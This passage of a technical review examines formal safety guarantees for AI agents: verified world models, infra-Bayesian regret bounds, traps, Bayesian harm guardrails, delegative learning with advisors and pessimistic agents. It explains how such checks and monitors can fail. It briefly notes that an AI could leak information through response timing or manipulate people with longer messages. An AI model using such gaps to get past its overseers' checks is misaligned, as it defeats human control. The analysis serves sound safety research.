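In a more ambitious example, Ammann suggests showing that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and showing that no pair lets the virus in. This is more feasible than predicting how often an infected person will cough, which would require simulating far too much of the body. The test is conservative, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only infection, so a DNA sequence that encodes a poison would need a different test.

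This reply addresses the objection that any difference between a model and the world invalidates a proof, but it doesn't explain how anyone knows that the temperature will stay below 50. Ammann points to a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound. The example shows that a simple model can support excellent play, but a robot can play well and still lose a few points, while a safety model that is accurate almost all the time can still miss the one case that matters.

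Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, they say that a world model can include its own uncertainty. This is true, but the earlier table shows that it has drawbacks. Second, they argue that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be too. This is a good reason to think that such models can exist inside an AI, but not that people could read or check them. Third, they argue that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to criticize, but a false assumption invalidates a bound even if it is explicit.

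Ammann says the approach suits areas that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Ammann considers it less suitable where much depends on what individual people do, and not promising for chatbots.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that conservative models can be both sound and non-vacuous "risible" and asked for a demonstration project. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring would be pointless if people really believed in the guarantee, which is unfair because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks the model. A stronger objection is that supporters discuss closed, well-understood areas when arguing that the method is feasible, but current and near-future AI in general when arguing that it is necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up, and that securing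 infrastructure would limit the damage other AI systems can do. That would be valuable, but it is less than a guarantee for a general-purpose AI.

Some disagreements are easier to resolve once it is clear what the world model has to cover. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper and of the proposal Hatfield-Dodds was criticising, replied in the same discussion that a biosafety board would instead draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. The world model would then have to cover the machine and the ways someone might tamper with it, but not the human body. Part of the coverage problem moves from the proof to the board, which still has to judge which sequences are safe.

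Another reader asked how anyone could produce a conservative model of human psychology. A further comment suggested assuming only that a message below a certain length cannot manipulate anyone. This model allows almost any human reaction to longer messages, so it is likely to cover reality, but people can use the AI only for a limited number of very short answers. Nobody knows what the length limit should be. Ammann's reply contains a related idea, which applies when a proof shows that a problem has only one correct solution. The AI can then either give that solution or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. The AI might still convey extra information through its response time.

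Critics have also argued that conservatism helps little, because a useful model must still distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. For example, if an AI writes software and the world model can't distinguish code with a hidden security flaw from safe code, all code counts as dangerous in the worst case, and nobody can run any of it. A model that can distinguish them may have to represent how code works almost as well as the AI does.

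Defenders of the approach reply that the model only has to predict what the specification mentions, and only for the outputs the AI can produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. Kolly and Segerie report a similar example from Dalrymple, that one can protect people's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. The rules of chess are much easier to learn than how to play well, so a verifier could use a simple, accurate model of the rules to check a player whose strategy nobody understands.

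The critics answer that the things a specification mentions may depend on almost anything else. This is truer of some specifications than others. Proving that an AI never copies itself to another computer requires a model of its own machine and the connections to it, while proving that its software never harms anyone requires a model of everybody who might use that software. The defenders' reply therefore works for narrow specifications, where the model can leave most of the world unspecified, but the critics have the better argument about a general ban on causing harm.

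### Partial laws and the square-free sequence

Learners face a version of this problem when no hypothesis fully describes the environment. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* examines how much protection a partial law gives in that case.

The first example is an ordinary learner that considers only bandits with fixed odds. One of its two actions is always worse. The learner takes the worse action as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the better action once the pattern breaks. In any bandit with fixed odds, the pattern soon breaks, so the learner takes the worse action only about twice on average, and its regret is tiny. But if the real environment's observations alternate forever, the learner never switches to the better action.

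A larger class can include the alternating sequence, but it will always lack others. Matolcsi's example is a sequence with a 1 at every *square-free* position, meaning one whose number isn't divisible by any square greater than 1. For example, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 are square-free, but 4, 8 and 9 are not. No environment with a finite number of states produces this sequence with more than a vanishingly small probability. A learner that considers only such environments can therefore follow a silly rule for the square-free sequence and still have low regret in every environment in its class.

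An infra-Bayesian learner can use a law that describes only part of the sequence. One such law requires a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the other positions open. It is true because numbers divisible by 4 or 9 are never square-free, and a counter with 36 states is enough to express it.

Suppose that each 1 adds 3 units to the learner's loss and that taking the worse action adds 1 more. About 61 per cent of whole numbers are square-free, so the silly rule's loss is about 3 × 0.608 + 1 = 2.82 per step. If the only true law in the class is the one that permits everything, the worst case is a 1 at every step, so the benchmark is a loss of 3 per step, which the silly rule meets. The partial law allows a 1 at only two-thirds of the positions, which lowers the benchmark to 2. The silly rule then exceeds the benchmark by 0.82 per step, so no learner with low regret can follow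 it.

The lowest possible loss on this sequence is 1.82, so the learner could still take the worse action on almost 18 per cent of steps without its loss exceeding 2. A more detailed law, which also requires a 0 at multiples of 25, reduces this to about 10 per cent. The guarantee improves as the law describes more of the sequence, but the learner never needs the complete rule.

### The hot stove

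The same slack explains Matolcsi's other main example. An agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. Its laws leave everything else open, including the weather, so its benchmark is set as if all of this goes as badly as possible. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. If this unexplained good luck is worth more than the pain of a burn, the agent can touch the stove and still do no worse than the benchmark, so the regret bound no longer rules out touching it.

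The delivery robot can waste good luck in the same way. Suppose the loose law is the only true one, the accident probability on route B is always 0.01, and the probability on route A happens to stay at 0.001. Always taking route A would earn 0.999 per trip, but the benchmark is only 0.998. The robot can take route B on one trip in nine forever and still average 0.999 − 0.009/9 = 0.998 per trip. This matches the benchmark, so the robot has zero regret despite about 1,000 avoidable accidents per million trips.

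A law that limits the probability on route A to 0.001 would raise the benchmark to 0.999 and remove the slack. Infra-Bayesian learners therefore need laws that account for most of the good things that happen to them, as well as the dangers.

One proposed remedy is to use laws under which the stove always burns and the average loss from everything else is at most some limit, which differs from law to law. Matolcsi objects that each law must specify the period over which to average. Whatever fixed periods the laws use, good and bad spells in the real environment might keep getting longer until none of the laws fits. If the period is the agent's whole life, the laws change with the length of that life, but the definition of learnability requires them to stay the same. If laws could change this way, one could have the stove turn things to gold after a number of burns equal to half the agent's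 lifespan, and the agent could test this only by spending half its life burning its hand.

In the comments on the post, Kosoy replied that touching the stove may be legitimate exploration. Scientists who played with chemicals may also have looked foolish, but their work led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that this agent has already explored and been burned many times, and that it is odd for the guarantee to depend on the weather. Kosoy accepted that the regret bound doesn't exclude the behaviour, but expected natural algorithms to avoid it, because they choose a plausible law and touch the stove only if that law makes touching it worthwhile. This is reassuring about those algorithms, but the protection comes from how they work rather than from the regret bound.

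Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement, that the agent's policy should approach one that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true law. This rules out some foolish policies. Suppose a bad observation brings a loss of 1, a good one brings no loss, and the agent can take a useless action that adds a loss of 0.1. Under the law that permits everything, the worst case contains only bad observations, so a policy of taking this action after each good observation counts as optimal. With noise, good observations sometimes occur, and the policy is no longer optimal.

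However, Kosoy soon noticed that under a more specific law, paying the 0.1 might lead to good observations, which would make the supposedly foolish policy right. Both laws can be true at once, and then there may be no policy optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that the agent may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never be certain that doing so has no hidden benefit.

Choosing the policy that does best on average under a prior doesn't solve the problem either. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a reward if the agent keeps taking the worse action until a certain time. The reward never comes, and a new message promises another. If the prior gives enough weight to laws under which such promises come true, and little to other laws under which the messages appear, the agent obeys for a substantial part of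 its life. Ordinary Bayesian agents can be misled in this way too. A prior that favours simple laws might prevent it, but Matolcsi knows of no proof.

This leaves open which laws a learner should start with. Matolcsi concludes that infra-Bayesian guarantees improve on classical ones but probably require a very broad class of detailed laws. Matolcsi also doubts that theory can identify a class that covers the real world and still fits inside an agent much smaller than the world. Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a rich and manageable class exists, because deep learning uses simple algorithms and succeeds in many fields. That success is some evidence that the world has regularities a limited learner can find. But a regret bound applies to a stated class of laws, and deep learning's success doesn't identify which laws to include.

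## Mistakes that cannot be undone

A learner has to act to find out about its surroundings, and some actions cannot be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a *trap* as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow in proportion to time whatever the agent does next. Sinking in a canal is a trap for the delivery robot, but a collision on route B is not, because the next trip starts as usual. Battery failure after ten years is not a trap either if it happens under every policy, because the best policy loses the same reward.

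### Two ramps

Suppose the robot's depot has two ramps. One leads to the street, where the robot earns 1 per round forever. The other drops it into the canal, where it earns 0 forever. The left ramp leads to the street in environment X, and the right ramp does in environment Y. The robot must choose in the first round, and it observes the same things beforehand in both environments. Any policy therefore picks the left ramp with the same probability p in both.

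An agent that knew the environment would earn T over T rounds. The robot earns pT on average in X and (1 − p)T in Y, so its expected regret is (1 − p)T in X and pT in Y. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Tossing a coin makes both T/2, which is 500,000 over a million rounds, and no policy can guarantee less.

In the earlier example with two routes, one of which always caused an accident, the robot's expected regret was only 0.5 however long it ran. Here the robot learns just as fast, after a single round, but it can no longer use what it has learned. More computing power would not help. A third option of waiting in the depot for 0.3 per round would not help either, if waiting reveals nothing about the ramps. A prior only affects whether the loss occurs in X or in Y. A robot that is 90 per cent sure of X and takes the left ramp has no regret in X and a regret of T in Y.

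Kosoy uses a very similar pair of environments to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T, even when there are only two possible environments. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent takes a serious risk whether or not it tries the action.

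Infra-Bayesian theory has the same problem because an ordinary environment is a special case of a law. If a class contains X and Y as separate laws, then by the same argument no learner can have low regret on both. One could instead use a single law that leaves open which ramp is safe. The worst-case value of each ramp is then 0, so the benchmark is 0, and a robot at the bottom of the canal has no regret. If waiting earns 0.3, the benchmark is 0.3 and the robot waits forever. The imprecise law makes the robot cautious but doesn't help it learn which ramp to take. Such caution can also increase regret. In simulations in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), an infra-Bayesian agent did at least as well as Bayesian ones in risky worlds but had higher regret in mostly safe ones.

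Kosoy also points out that whether a situation contains a trap depends on which uncertainty one counts as the agent's ignorance. Suppose there is only one environment, in which a fair coin decides at the start which ramp is safe. Even an agent that knows this environment perfectly earns only T/2 on average, so every policy that takes a ramp at once has zero regret. The robot still sinks half the time. A regret bound doesn't limit this kind of loss, because the benchmark already includes it.

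### Theorems that assume every mistake can be repaired

Most regret theorems assume that no mistake is permanent. Kosoy describes two common ways to do this. One is to assume that the environment has no traps, for instance because the agent can always get back to any state it has left. The other is to reset the agent after each episode. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still rely on the no-traps assumption.

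Some theorems about episodes don't require an actual reset. They compare the agent only with the best policy starting from the agent's current position, so earlier mistakes don't count against it. Plaut and colleagues observe that an agent that has entered Hell is a success by this measure, since every action there is equally good.

Kosoy adds that algorithms with this kind of guarantee for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying random actions. Suppose the robot passes the canal on every trip, takes a random action there on 1 per cent of trips, and half of those actions send it into the water. Its chance of surviving 1,000 trips is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7 per cent. Kosoy considers such methods unacceptable for controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery, unless a simulation is good enough to train the system safely.

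In the infra-Bayesian bandit setting, no mistake can harm a later round. The infra-Bayesian theorems for actions with lasting effects assume either episodes or communicating laws.

According to Kosoy, traps mean that no regret bound can cover the class of all computable environments, and that an agent can't in general learn hypotheses about the physical universe. Other agents add to the problem because they remember. If the robot blocks a shopkeeper's door once and the shopkeeper never accepts a delivery again, the robot can't return to its earlier state. Kosoy has nevertheless argued for keeping regret bounds in some form instead of settling for agents that do well on average under their own prior. Such an agent can perform badly in the actual world if it wrongly suspects that a harmless action is fatal, because it will never try the action and find out.

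### Ruling out a trap in advance

A verifier can use a world model to identify a dangerous route before the robot takes it. Suppose a new route D crosses a swing bridge over the canal, and the model bounds the probability that the robot falls in at 0.0001 per trip. Over 1,000 trips, the chance of falling in is then at most 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5 per cent. If the operator accepts no more than 1 per cent, the verifier rejects this plan, although it would approve 100 trips. A learner without the model would have to lose robots to estimate the risk per trip.

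This works only if the model represents the trap. If the designers didn't know that the bridge opens, the model contains no state in which the robot is under water, and the verifier correctly proves that the robot never reaches such a state. A runtime monitor can help with ordinary errors in the model, but here it has to raise the alarm before the robot drives onto the open bridge.

The specification must also forbid the trap. If it only limits collisions, a robot stuck on the canal bed satisfies it, because that robot will not collide with anyone again. A limited approval period can leave a similar gap. Suppose the verifier approves 100 trips, and the robot ends the last one on thin ice that gives way the next morning. The proof is correct even though the robot made the fatal mistake during the approved period, because the harm came after the period ended. The specification should therefore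 require the robot to finish in a state from which a verified backup can bring it home.

The verifier can't solve the two-ramp problem either. If the world model allows either ramp to be fatal, the guaranteed probability of staying dry is zero for both, so the verifier rejects both. This is safe, but the robot makes no deliveries until somebody finds out which ramp leads to the street and corrects the model.

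### A guardrail that trusts the most worrying plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024, since revised) asks whether a system can learn enough of the world model from data to block harmful actions before they happen. The system builds on the three-part design of guaranteed-safe AI, but it keeps many candidate theories of the world and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. Before every action, a *guardrail* estimates the risk of harm and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

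Averaging the theories' risk estimates isn't safe enough. Suppose three theories are equally probable, and an action has no chance of causing harm under two of them but a 90 per cent chance under the third. The average is 30 per cent, but if the third theory is true, the real risk is three times as high. Using the highest estimate from any theory would be safe but useless, since some far-fetched theory will assign a high risk to almost every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is plausible and predicts a high risk of harm.

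Their first bound is for independent data, where each observation is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Let P(τ | D) be the probability of theory τ given the data D, and let h(τ) be the risk of harm from the proposed action according to τ. The *cautious theory* τ̃ is the one that makes the product P(τ | D) × h(τ) largest. The result states that, with probability 1, there comes a point after which

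h(τ\*) ≤ h(τ̃),

where τ\* is the true theory. In other words, the real risk is never higher than the cautious theory's estimate from then on.

With enough independent data, the true theory, τ\*, becomes more probable than any other. By definition, the product of probability and estimated risk is at least as large for τ̃ as for τ\*, so if τ̃ is no more probable than τ\*, its risk estimate must be at least as high. For example, if the true theory has probability 0.6 and gives a risk of 0.1, while a rival has probability 0.4 and gives a risk of 0.3, the products are 0.06 and 0.12. The guardrail therefore uses the rival's estimate of 0.3, which is above the true risk of 0.1.

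The theorem doesn't establish how much data is needed for its guarantee to hold. Early on, the true theory might have probability 0.1 and a risk of 0.5, while a rival has probability 0.9 and a risk of 0.1. The products of probability and risk are then 0.05 and 0.09, so the guardrail uses the rival's estimate of 0.1 when the real risk is 0.5. Irreversible harm may occur before the guarantee takes effect.

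An agent's data are rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it does. A robot that never goes near the left ramp collects no evidence about it, and theories that disagree about that ramp stay equally probable forever. The second bound allows for dependent data. It relies on the true theory being unlikely ever to look very implausible. For any δ, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior probability. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of this probability to a share price that doesn't rise on average. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ, one could profit on average by buying the share and waiting for it to grow that much.

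The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ × P(τ\*), where P(τ\*) is the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

h(τ\*) ≤ the highest h(τ) among the theories kept,

at all times and for every proposed action. This guarantee holds from the first step, so it is the better of the two for irreversible harm. The cost is a great deal of caution. With 1,024 equally likely theories and 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A theory with a probability of one in 20,000 can then veto an action.

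Both bounds require the true theory to be on the list with a prior probability above zero. This is the realizability assumption that infra-Bayesian theory was designed to weaken. If the true theory is missing, independent data will favour the theories closest to it, but a theory can predict ordinary days well and still be wrong about the one day the bridge opens. One open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is to find bounds that need only partial explanations of the data. Infra-Bayesian laws are partial explanations, but the published theorems about them bound regret, not the risk of a first disaster.

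### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a slot machine that can explode. The agent chooses among ten arms, each described by ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features are valuable. An arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has, and random noise is added to each reward. The agent knows every arm's features but starts with all 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists equally likely. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes, which happens when a single reward exceeds a fixed limit. The limit is roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to make the machine explode.

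The researchers compared the two cautious guardrails with one that averages over all the theories and a "cheating" one that uses the true theory, running 10,000 episodes for each setting. The cheating guardrail almost eliminated explosions when its threshold was low enough. With a threshold of 0.1 it often failed, because 25 actions with a 10 per cent risk each give a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion. The threshold per action has to be lower when the system will take more actions. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, it would have to be about 0.002 for 25 actions and about 0.00000005 for a million.

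When α was near zero, the guardrail for dependent data rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was near 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. The guardrail for independent data was about as cautious as the one for dependent data with a low α, even though the experiment violated its assumptions.

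A separate test measured how often the bound was correct. For larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often overall than the theorem guarantees, but this result came from less dangerous actions. When an action's true risk was 50 per cent, the guardrail usually underestimated it. The theorem does not apply at these values of α, since with 1,024 equally likely theories α must be below about 0.001. The experiment therefore supports the theorem, but it also shows that an agent may be able to do little at the settings where the theorem holds.

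Like the verifier, this guardrail blocks both ramps, because one plausible theory makes the left ramp fatal and another makes the right ramp fatal. Bengio and colleagues name excessive caution as the first problem to solve and suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

### Asking an advisor

Kosoy had already proved a regret bound for an agent with such a helper. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act or let an *advisor* choose from the same actions. If the advisor chooses, the agent then sees the advisor's action and its result.

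In the two-ramp example, the robot needs to delegate only once. Suppose it knows that its advisor, an experienced local courier, never takes a fatal ramp. The robot delegates the first decision, sees the courier take the left ramp, and concludes that it is in environment X. Its regret is then zero in both environments, whereas without the advisor it was at least T/2 in one of them. The argument for T/2 no longer applies because the courier's choice differs between X and Y.

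Kosoy requires only that the advisor, here the courier, be *ε-sane*. An ε-sane advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state takes the best long-term action with a probability greater than ε. If ε is 0.1, the courier may choose a poor but harmless route almost nine times out of ten. An agent that always delegated would do no better than the courier, so the agent must also learn to act for itself.

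The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. One of them must be true, and there must be finitely many states and actions. The algorithm divides time into intervals and does the following in each:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to current probabilities and works out the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current state.
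3. If so, it takes the action. If not, it delegates.
4. It updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

An action that passes the check is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, because a sane advisor never takes a fatal action. If an action fails the check, the agent asks the advisor. The advisor has more than an ε chance of taking that action under the hypothesis in use but no chance under another, so watching the advisor helps the agent tell the two hypotheses apart. The agent therefore needs to ask less and less often.

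In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes first described the agent as limited to actions it had seen the human take. Kosoy corrected this, explaining that the agent may take any action it is fairly confident the human *could* take in that situation, so it doesn't need to see a demonstration in every state. Byrnes also notes that the agent and the human must share the same controls and take turns, as when both can type on one keyboard. The theorem applies less easily to a human and a robot cooking together, because their arms can't perform exactly the same actions.

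The bound uses a discount factor γ, which gives a reward n rounds ahead a weight of γ^n. About H = 1/(1 − γ) rounds then matter to the agent. Total regret is at most C × Ξ × H^(3/4), where C is an unspecified constant and

Ξ = (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (t + 1))^(1/4).

Here N is the number of hypotheses, |A| is the number of actions, and t is roughly the number of rounds' worth of reward that a non-fatal mistake can lose. With high probability, the number of delegations grows only as H^(1/4). For a million rounds, ignoring the other factors, regret is about 32,000 and the agent delegates to the advisor about 32 times.

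The other factors in the bound are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 9, Ξ is about 129. Since regret cannot exceed H, the bound rules out nothing until H is greater than Ξ⁴, which is about 276 million rounds even if C is only 1. At fifty trips a day, the robot would need about 15,000 years to complete that many. The theorem shows that learning with traps is possible in principle, but its bound is far too weak to serve as a safety certificate.

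Regret bounds have one advantage when mistakes are fatal. They can limit the chance of sinking in the first round, because sinking then loses the reward of the whole run. A bound of √T does not limit the chance of a first ordinary accident, as the conversion to expected violations showed. If the best policy earns the maximum in every round, a regret of at most H^(3/4) limits the chance of sinking in the first round to H^(−1/4), or about 3 per cent for a million rounds. Some risk always remains, because the algorithm may discard the true hypothesis by mistake.

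Plaut and colleagues extended this approach to infinitely many states, which matters because a real agent rarely sees the same state twice. Their agent asks a mentor for help whenever it has not seen its intended action taken in a sufficiently similar state. Its regret is how far its reward falls short of the mentor's. Both regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constants and logarithms, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring those factors, a million steps gives about 32,000 with one dimension and about 534,000 with ten, so with ten the agent might ask for help on more than half of its steps.

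The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, and what the mentor does in one state must be nearly as good in similar states. The edge of a canal is a hard case, because a few centimetres separate a safe position from a fatal one. Plaut and colleagues reply that a proper description would make two such positions dissimilar, but someone still has to find that description.

They also say that Kosoy's bound grows linearly with the number of states. That number doesn't appear in the bound, which depends on the number of hypotheses instead.

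### Avoiding whatever has never happened

A third approach doesn't require the designers to describe the trap. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an agent that considers its world models in order of probability, keeping the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. The agent may hand over the decision to a mentor who seems likely to do sufficiently better, and must do so if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

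Suppose no robot has ever driven onto the ice. The true model of the world has a variant that is identical until a robot first drives onto the ice, after which all rewards are zero forever. The robot has no evidence against this variant, because the two models have made the same predictions so far. If the variant is among the models the robot keeps, driving onto the ice has a worst-case value of zero, so the robot does something else or asks the mentor. The same argument works for any event the robot can recognise with its models, whether or not the designers thought of it.

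Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes such an event for the first time, unless the mentor chooses the action, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the variant's prior probability divided by w. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, a 95 per cent guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999995. The agent must then account for many improbable models, and it will avoid many harmless novelties, such as a newly opened street. Letting the mentor act for a while first can help, because the evidence may raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

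The paper also proves that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking approaches zero. These results hold only in the limit, and they compare the agent with the mentor from whatever position the agent has reached. An agent already in the canal would satisfy them, so the safety theorem has to rule that case out. Cohen and Hutter say that regret bounds are impossible in general environments because of traps. Their agent also needs the true environment and the mentor's policy to be among its models, and with a broad class of models nobody could compute its choices.

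### Who has to know about the trap

In every case, someone or something has to supply information that the agent can't safely collect for itself.

| Approach | At the two ramps | What must contain the missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Verified policy | Blocks both until the model says which is safe | World model and specification |
| Regret bound for communicating laws | Excludes the case by assumption | Nothing, if the world really has no traps |
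| Bengio and colleagues | Blocks both until evidence favours one | Prior that includes the true theory, and data about harm |
| Kosoy's delegative learner | Asks, then acts | Advisor, and a finite list that includes the truth |
| Cohen and Hutter | Asks the mentor | Mentor, and a prior that includes the truth |

The verified design relies most heavily on the people who build the model, because they must describe the trap explicitly before the system starts. Outsiders can inspect that description, and nobody has to be on hand while the system runs. The Bayesian guardrail depends instead on the prior. Its designers don't need to know which theory is true, but their list of theories must include the true one, and they can't check that by reading the list.

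An advisor has to avoid traps but need not be able to describe them. The courier can avoid driving into the canal without ever having thought of it as a hazard. Kosoy argues that people already have the knowledge needed for any task they can do, but that this knowledge is often complex and partly intuitive, so learning from them may be easier than writing it all down.

This advantage disappears when the system does something that no person has done safely. An advisor can show a robot how to cross a city, but nobody has run an AI system that is much more capable than its overseers. A verifier needs a model of what such a system could do, and a delegative learner needs an advisor who already avoids the fatal actions. If an action looks harmless to everyone but is irreversible, the advisor may take it first.

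## Computation, and what has been built so far

Some of the agents described so far are impossible to run. Cohen and Hutter's agent would need an infeasible amount of computation if its class of models were broad, and Appel and Kosoy prove their regret bounds without offering an efficient algorithm. With verified designs, the obstacle is instead that someone must first produce a model, a specification and a proof.

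### A fast learner for one class of laws

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak identified a class of laws for which a learner can have both low regret and a manageable running time. They call a learner efficient only if its computing time is *polynomial*, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds and the length of the problem's description. Its regret must also grow no faster than T^c for some c below 1. If average regret only had to approach zero, a very slow learner could qualify by putting off each long calculation until enough rounds had passed that the calculation was short by comparison.

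In this class, actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, each with any number of dimensions. The reward is linear, and each law is a set of linear equations linking the action to the expected outcome. These laws are a special case of those in Kosoy's thesis, and the requirement that no law come too close to a tangent still applies.

Suppose we combine the coordinates of an action and its expected outcome into a single point. The points that the true law allows lie on a flat surface, such as a line or a plane, and the learner has to locate that surface. Each surprising outcome would reveal a new direction of the surface if there were no noise, but noise prevents any single observation from establishing a direction. The learner therefore keeps an *ellipsoid*, a stretched ball, which grows in the directions where outcomes have appeared.

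In the simpler of the paper's two algorithms, the learner repeats each action for a block of n rounds. It first tries any action for which the ellipsoid contains no outcome. Otherwise, it takes the action whose worst outcome within the ellipsoid is best. If the block's average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid, the learner has lost at most about 1/√n per round, the typical error of an average over n rounds. If the average lies outside, the learner may lose as much as n over the block, but the ellipsoid's volume then grows by a constant factor, which can happen only about log n times. Total regret over T rounds is therefore about n log n + T/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best block length for a million rounds is about 10,000, and regret is also about 10,000.

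The second algorithm reduces this to about √T, or 1,000, and no learner can make regret grow more slowly than √T. It updates the ellipsoid as soon as the average outcome is surprising enough given the number of rounds averaged, rather than waiting for a fixed block to end. When it scores an action, it also considers outcomes outside the ellipsoid, but adds a bonus to the reward of unfamiliar ones. This makes an unfamiliar outcome less likely to count as the worst case, so actions the learner has hardly tried get high scores.

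The constants are large here too. In the smallest version, one number describes the action, another describes the outcome, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a million rounds, one term of the exact bound alone is about 240,000, and the bound rules out no amount of regret before about 35,000 rounds. The paper proves that the algorithm runs in polynomial time but reports no experiments.

### Small changes that make learning intractable

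Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small changes to this class make efficient learning NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

One of the proofs uses the *maximum cut* problem, which is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An action assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each node, so the possible actions form a cube. Kosoy and Pathak construct a law under which an action's worst-case value rises as the numbers on linked nodes move apart. Some corner of the cube is then a best action. It assigns 1 to every node in one group and −1 to every node in the other, and this division solves the maximum cut problem. With 40 nodes, the cube has about 1.1 trillion corners.

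Finding the best action is therefore hard even for an agent that knows the law. To extend this to learning, Kosoy and Pathak suppose that an efficient learner exists and simulate it against an adversary that always picks the worst outcome. If the learner's regret is low, an action from a randomly chosen round is probably close to the best one, so an efficient learner with low regret would solve an NP-hard problem.

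The table lists the changes they consider, with an everyday case of each. A *simplex* is a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions.

| Change to the class | Everyday case | Efficient learning |
|---|---|---|
| Actions form a cube or another shape with flat faces | Many dials, each with its own limits | NP-hard |
| Outcomes form a simplex | One of several categories occurs | NP-hard |
| The action multiplies the outcome in the equations | A price multiplies the quantity sold | NP-hard |
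| Actions form a simplex | A random choice among a few options | Possible with a standard bandit algorithm |

Dials and categories are very common, so the tractable class is narrow. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases of large problems. An agent with four dials can treat the 16 corners of its range as separate actions and use a standard algorithm. For larger problems, a subroutine that finds the best action under any known law would help, but it isn't always enough. Kosoy and Pathak give an example in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

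In the maximum cut example, a verifier only needs to compute the worst-case value of one given action, which is quick, while low regret requires finding an action whose value is close to the highest, which is hard.

### Infra-Bayesian agents in simulation

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented a working infra-Bayesian agent for problems without states. Its beliefs are sets of distributions, with extra bookkeeping to keep its plans consistent as it learns. The program stores only the corners of each set, since the worst case always occurs at a corner. As a check, they gave the agent a single distribution. It then behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four bandit problems with two actions.

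Their next test resembles the robot's problem. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and action 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes action 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It can get up to 0.3 less per step than the better action in the actual environment would give, whereas an agent that always takes action 1 can get up to 0.5 less. The comparison with Bayesian agents is weak because they were certain of one extreme case from the start. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose action 2.

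They also tested the agent on *Newcomb's problem*, in which it takes either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1. A predictor puts $10 in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the open one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α dollars on average, and taking both earns 1 + 10(1 − α). Taking only the closed box is better when α is above 0.55, and the agent chose the better option both above and below that value. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test did not require it to learn anything.

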